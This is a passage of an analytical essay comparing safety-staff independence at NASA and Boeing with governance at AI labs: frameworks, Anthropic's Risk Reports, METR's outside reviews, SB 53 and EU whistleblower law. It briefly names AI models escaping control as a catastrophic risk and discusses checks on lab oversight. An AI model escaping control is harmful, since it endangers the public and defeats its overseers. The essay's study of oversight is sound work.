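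The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the outside body that advises NASA on safety, accepted Griffin's change, but its *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) describes the new arrangement as slow to arrive, well established at headquarters and patchy at the centres. The panel also found that people at Shuttle meetings now argued openly and welcomed dissent, "in refreshing contrast to times past".

In 2018 NASA reviewed whether the arrangement still met the Board's intent. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that senior officials dropped a proposal to narrow the arrangement's scope and kept the independent funding. They also told the chief financial officer to look for gaps in that funding, and they wanted staff to have a clearer way to escalate disagreements. This protection did not cover some safety staff. According to slides NASA presented to the National Academies, a safety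 lead whose project pays them can support the technical authority but does not hold it.

The arrangement was still under strain in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports that the safety panel was worried leadership changes, staff departures and uncertain budgets could weaken oversight. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960.

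In a statement that year, NASA also acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions about Starliner, a Boeing capsule whose first crewed flight ran into propulsion trouble in 2024. NASA had set up the technical authority about 20 years earlier to prevent that sort of influence. NASA still made the cautious choice in the most important decision, bringing the capsule back empty and sending the two astronauts home on a SpaceX craft.

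### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Boeing's problem was different because some of its employees checked its aircraft on behalf of the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new design meets safety rules before airlines can fly it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work. Since 2009 Boeing has been able to choose and manage the employees who do this work, known at the time of the 737 MAX as authorised representatives. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees individually and they dealt with it directly.

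Delegation gives decisions to Boeing's engineers, who know the aircraft better than any outsider could, and lets the FAA concentrate on whatever is new or risky. But the person who decides whether a design complies is paid by the company that needs the approval. The share of delegated work can also grow. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, but 79 of 91 by November 2016.

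Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee published their final report on the crashes in September 2020. They described several instances in which authorised representatives had failed to give the FAA important information. Sometimes a representative raised a concern inside Boeing but did not pass it on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

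In 2013, for example, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative, who was acting for the FAA, agreed that they could use the name MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The representative may have considered this technically accurate, but agreeing to it helped Boeing avoid a question that the FAA might have wanted to ask.

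The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among the authorised representatives who responded, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. The survey predates both crashes, so hindsight can't have influenced the answers, and it included people on projects where nothing went wrong. But "potential" undue pressure could mean anything from a threat to an impatient email, and there is no comparable survey from another manufacturer to show whether 39% was unusual.

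The committee's staff also blamed the FAA, finding that its managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing replied that it had learned hard lessons from its mistakes and had cooperated fully. Experts appointed by the Department of Transportation had concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound overall and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it.

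### The 2020 Act and its results

Congress kept delegation but tried to protect the people who do the delegated work. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each person a large manufacturer picks for that work and to give them FAA advisers they can consult directly. Supervisors may not harass, berate or threaten them to influence their decisions, or give them other duties that conflict with that work. The company must investigate reports of interference and send the results to the FAA. The Act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

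Congress required an expert panel to review safety at Boeing, and the panel reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. Boeing had restructured the management of its certification staff. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and about whom to furlough first. The panel also found that some employees still hesitated to report safety concerns because they feared retaliation, and that senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture very differently.

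Pressure continued in at least one case after the Act's ban took effect, but the FAA was able to find out and act. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most were quality problems, but the FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification staff to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The staff member had already decided that the aircraft did not comply. The proposed fine was a fraction of the price of one aircraft, so the risk to Boeing's reputation was probably the larger deterrent.

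### The two cases compared

| | NASA safety staff before Columbia | Boeing's authorised representatives before the 2020 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly the programmes they checked | Boeing |
| Reporting line | Managers at the space centres, with advice from headquarters | Boeing managers, though they acted for the FAA |
| Stop authority | Signed the launch certificate but relied on the programme's analysis | Could refuse to approve work that the FAA had delegated to them |
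| Workload | Repeated staff cuts; one safety person for the Shuttle's manager | Tight schedules; a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 representatives |
| Career risk | Low prestige | 29% of survey respondents feared the consequences of reporting pressure |

Boeing's representatives had more formal power than NASA's safety staff and did the detailed technical work that NASA's staff lacked the resources to do. Neither advantage was enough while Boeing controlled their pay and careers. NASA's civil servants had no shares and little to gain personally from a launch, yet they accepted the programme's view of the foam. Money and fear explain more of what happened at Boeing, and dependence on other people's analysis explains more of what happened at NASA. Most AI safety staff probably face some of both, because they hold shares in their company and often need its engineers to explain an odd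 result.

Investigators in these inquiries counted staff positions and traced who reported to whom, but they wrote little about stress and did not measure exhaustion. The inquiries are therefore poor evidence about burnout.

### Did the reforms make anything safer?

The Shuttle flew 87 missions safely between Challenger and Columbia under much the same funding arrangements that the Board blamed, but nobody held an inquiry into those missions because inquiries follow disasters. Vaughan adds that the benefits of earlier reforms are hard to see in hindsight, because any accident that the post-Challenger changes prevented would have left no trace.

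The flights after Columbia don't settle the matter either. NASA flew 22 more and lost nobody, but it had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 67% chance of completing the next 22 safely. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a much longer safe run would not show what the technical authority had contributed.

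Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2016 survey at Boeing, which would be the simplest way to see whether the Act reduced pressure. Counting reports of interference would be less useful because, as with federal whistleblowers, a rise might only mean that more people were speaking up. For both organisations, the case for independent funding and protection from managers is plausible, but it is based on how the failures happened rather than on measured improvement.

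After the crashes, the FAA took over the final safety certification of each new 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing's staff do this again in alternate weeks. This is close to a test, apparently an unintended one, of whether employment by the manufacturer affects the verdict. If airlines later find more faults in the aircraft that Boeing's staff approved, that would be evidence that it does. However, Boeing knows whose week it is and could time its deliveries accordingly. The comparison would also cover only finished aircraft, so it would not show whether employees can resist pressure over a new design, which is where the 737 MAX went wrong.

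## Documents and laws: which protections AI labs have now

Since 2020, US law has barred Boeing supervisors from threatening the employees who certify its aircraft. No equivalent law covers the people who judge whether an AI model is safe to release. Their protection comes mostly from documents that their employer wrote and can change, and partly from a few recent whistleblowing laws.

The table compares five labs. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely on the safety frameworks those labs published in 2025, which they may have changed since. "Unpublished" means the framework does not settle the point. The METR pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, was an outside assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside labs.

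| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires, pays and can dismiss the head of safety | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Who receives the findings | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and a trust | Internal councils | A leadership team | A "risk owner" for each risk |
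| Who can stop a release | CEO; the board can reverse the decision | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils | The leadership team | Unpublished |
| Internal audit | Legal and compliance reviews only | Internal reviews, plus a roughly yearly outside check of procedure | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Outside checks | At the company's choice; joined METR pilot | Compulsory in two situations; joined METR pilot | Joined METR pilot | Joined METR pilot | Not in METR pilot |
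| How staff report a concern | Company policy on raising concerns | Anonymous or named reports, with a route to the board | Unpublished | Unpublished | Anonymous reports of breaches |

### The power to hire and fire

The protection in the first row is probably the most important, and none of the five labs has it. A formal right to refuse was not enough for Boeing's certification staff, whose employer controlled their pay.

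Anthropic comes closest to having a protected post. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and oversees whether safety work gets enough resources. The officer and the CEO jointly decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If both must approve, the officer can block a release by refusing. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints the officer, sets their pay and can dismiss them. If the CEO can replace the officer, the CEO could get around a refusal by appointing someone willing to approve the release.

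Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company who can appoint members of its board. The trust and the board normally see a Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of its models' dangers, only after the CEO and the officer have approved it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out an exception. The board and the trust must themselves approve the decision to go ahead if it depends partly on rivals' models being dangerous too.

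Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust did not demand one for the August 2026 Risk Report. METR reviewed parts of that Risk Report anyway, so the trust may have thought a demand was unnecessary.

In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would help only if OpenAI also changed how it picks the group's members, because a CEO who lost the override could appoint more agreeable people.

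OpenAI's lawyers also have a large role in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Several executives, including the head of safety systems, can propose changes, but the legal department runs the process and decides which changes are necessary. The board's Safety and Security Committee sees material changes "for oversight". Compliance officers in the surveys rated reporting to the legal department worse than any other arrangement. However, this document exists to satisfy regulators, and OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

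One useful protection in the same document is OpenAI's promise to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might stop holding. A researcher who later sees one of those conditions come true can cite the company's own words, which is easier than making the case from scratch.

OpenAI has also added more checks before a release. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These checks make a dangerous model easier to stop, but they strengthen the safety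 staff only if those staff can refuse approval at one of them and keep their jobs.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, which could have meant pausing. Version 3.0 of its policy ended that promise. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful lab can no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

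A pause removes the risk from the lab's own models but may add some risk elsewhere, so it helps only if it removes more risk than it adds. This logic is sound, but the company estimating both amounts makes money if it concludes that it should continue. The experiments on auditors suggest that people get this kind of judgement wrong in their own favour.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can contain the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

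These conditions are hard to meet. A researcher who wants a pause now needs evidence about other companies' secrets, as well as the evidence about Anthropic's models that the old rule required. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors, all with good safeguards, and an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all five only about 17% of the time.

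The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments". Supporters of the change can answer that a promise the company expected to break would not have protected anyone. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it did delay a training run that November, but the CEO made that decision. An employee could have quoted the old rule in a meeting, but can't invoke a freedom that belongs to the company.

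### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

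Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the score from combining the best available answers (75%). Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer in detail, and three others (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) mentioned a related role. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, described no such role. Stelling and colleagues also complain that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

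These scores measure what companies have written down, so a lab could score well without following its own document, or badly because it has documented few of its good habits. The scoring also involves judgement, and it predates both Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Still, the low governance scores are harder to excuse than the others, because companies have known how to set up an audit department for decades, while nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

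### What internal and outside auditors could do

Gomez and colleagues describe three things that a lab's internal auditors could examine. The first is the model itself, for instance whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves. The second is the systems around it, such as monitoring and access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third is governance, including who may override a safety finding and whether concerns reach the board.

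Auditing models gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive, it can delay releases, and its results quickly go out of date. Auditing governance is the cheapest of the three and causes the least delay, because reporting lines change less often than models do. OpenAI's reorganisations suggest, however, that reporting lines can also change quite often. Auditing governance is also the most relevant to lost influence. An auditor could count how many of last year's safety recommendations the company adopted, how many it rejected with reasons, and how many it forgot.

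Outside auditors are more independent, but labs worry about exposing secrets to them. As a compromise, Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists, with fewer people allowed to see the most sensitive material. They also link this proposal to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must decide who assures the board that risk management works, but can choose how to do this.

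Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of outside audit. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which is the near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors get more access to confidential information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods before people can move between labs and auditors, new ways of paying auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports changing how auditors are paid and chosen, although it tested those changes only in combination.

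Anthropic's yearly outside review is narrower. The company limits it to whether staff followed the policy's main procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. Reviewers would notice a skipped test but might miss a test that measures the wrong thing.

### An outside review as a test for capture

Captured reviewers can't report their own capture, but someone else can examine the same evidence and check whether it supports the same conclusion. Anthropic has let METR do this several times since October 2025.

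In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it.

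METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release. But it found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

A small survey proves little. If ten researchers answer and none thinks the model could do their job, the share of all researchers who think so could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate a sample of ten would include no such person about one time in 20.

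So Anthropic's staff reached the same conclusion as METR, but with a weak argument. Captured reviewers who had decided on the answer first would likely do this, but so would well-informed people who knew from using the model every day that it was harmless and wrote up their reasons carelessly. The miscounted answer made the model look safer, but one error could easily be an accident.

After reading the August 2026 report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version,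 its central estimate was just under two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is technically true of 1.97, but a reader would take it to mean a comfortable distance, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If Brinsa's account is right, the people who wrote the private version were candid about the uncertainty, and that candour disappeared somewhere between the private report and the public one. This sounds more like lost influence than captured staff, though it could also be ordinary editing by someone who wanted a shorter sentence.

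Anthropic had also reworded its own threshold for automated research in April and July 2026. The July version took effect a week before the date the August report covers. It clarified that a steady overall pace of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if that pace would have been much slower without AI. Moving a threshold as a model gets close to it may be a sign of capture. But Anthropic published the change and gave a coherent reason, that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The wording matters because crossing the threshold makes an outside review compulsory if the public report leaves out important information.

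### Who reviews the reviewer?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company socially. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a building that also hosts lab staff. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, dating or living with its employees. It does not bar employees' friends, although Kwak's theory of cultural capture is largely about such relationships.

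Anthropic also has some control over what METR publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed another part of the August report for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a larger study published in November, lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that the details could help other AI developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, but outsiders now have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, just as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

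Honest experts disagree, so a harsher verdict from an outsider doesn't prove that a safety team has been captured. The direction of the disagreements over many reviews is more informative. If Anthropic and METR differed only at random, Anthropic would be the more lenient one in five straight disagreements about 3% of the time. However, a reviewer's job is to find weaknesses, so METR would probably be more critical even if Anthropic's safety team were perfectly independent. Comparing labs would be better. If METR used the same methods on four companies and found one consistently more lenient about similar evidence, METR's general severity couldn't explain the difference.

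### Reporting a concern inside the company

Anthropic's reporting rules are the most detailed of the five. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or by name, and can choose a recipient who doesn't work for the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets quarterly updates on reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic promises to protect people who report, and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses that forbid people from disclosing that the clauses exist, a practice OpenAI abandoned in 2024.

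But the channel is for breaches of the policy, and a researcher might believe that the model is dangerous even though everyone followed the rules. Anthropic reports that since February 2026 employees have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible breaches, which may help in borderline cases.

Employees are also supposed to notice if the public version of a Risk Report hides too much. Anthropic was previously required to give the complete version to all staff with regular clearance. In July 2026 it reduced this requirement to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. That is still many people who could object, though it matters whether they include people management doesn't favour.

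### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for safety staff at AI labs. It protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and injures someone. Most safety staff who work on catastrophic risks should qualify, but contractors and most engineers don't.

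SB 53 covers an employee's disclosure that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they disclose, not proof.

Covered employees can report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix it. The company may not punish them for reporting or forbid it by contract. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. All five labs in the table are probably large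 enough for this rule to apply, so "unpublished" in its last row should not mean that a lab has no channel.

In court, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard than usual, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This should give employees better odds than they have under Sarbanes-Oxley, but there is not yet a body of decided cases to confirm it.

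SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. How well the law protects staff depends on how specific the framework is. If a lab promises to finish a certain test before every release, an employee can report a release without it, but a promise to test "as appropriate" leaves very little to report. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to keep their frameworks vague, which hurts their safety staff most.

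SB 53 mostly doesn't cover reports of lesser harms. Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising in ChatGPT, for example, would not qualify for protection. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a superior, but many harmful practices are legal.

### European law and the federal bills

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act. It protects a wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and the EU's AI Office runs an online channel for reports to it. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

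The directive covers breaches of law, so it may not protect someone who reports a serious risk that breaks no rule. The voluntary Code of Practice goes a little further, because companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, but Meta refused. It is uncertain how much EU law would help someone employed in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law instead.

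As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, let them report concerns to Congress, and protect warnings about substantial and specific dangers even if no law had been broken.

Transformer, an AI news site, described three broader proposals that December in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws, such as California's, in force. The draft SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Staff could then talk to an official on site, much as Boeing's certification staff can now talk to FAA advisers. But most of that draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress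 ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Would telling an outside evaluator be protected?

OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, which partly concerned contact with METR, made this a practical question. It will come up more often, because Anthropic's CEO promised in September 2026 to give embedded outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and evaluators who work in the office will also hear things in informal conversation.

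SB 53 protects employees who report to certain recipients, and independent evaluators aren't among them. An employee who sends a worrying test result to the attorney general is therefore much better protected than one who sends it to an evaluator such as METR. This could differ if the evaluator were working for a government agency, or if another law applied. The European directive lets a company appoint a third party to run its internal reporting channel. If a lab appointed its evaluator for that role, telling the evaluator would count as an internal report.

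Often the company has hired the evaluator and asked its staff to cooperate, so the dispute is about how much the employee was allowed to share, not about whistleblowing. That depends on the employee's instructions, whether the evaluator had signed a confidentiality agreement, and what the information was. Sharing a summary of a failed test is very different from sharing a model's weights. None of this settles who is right about the October dismissals.

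Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. Lawmakers could extend these to employees who answer an auditor's questions, though perhaps not to sharing model weights or personal data. A lab could do much the same without a law by telling staff in writing what they may share with each evaluator and whom to ask when they aren't sure.
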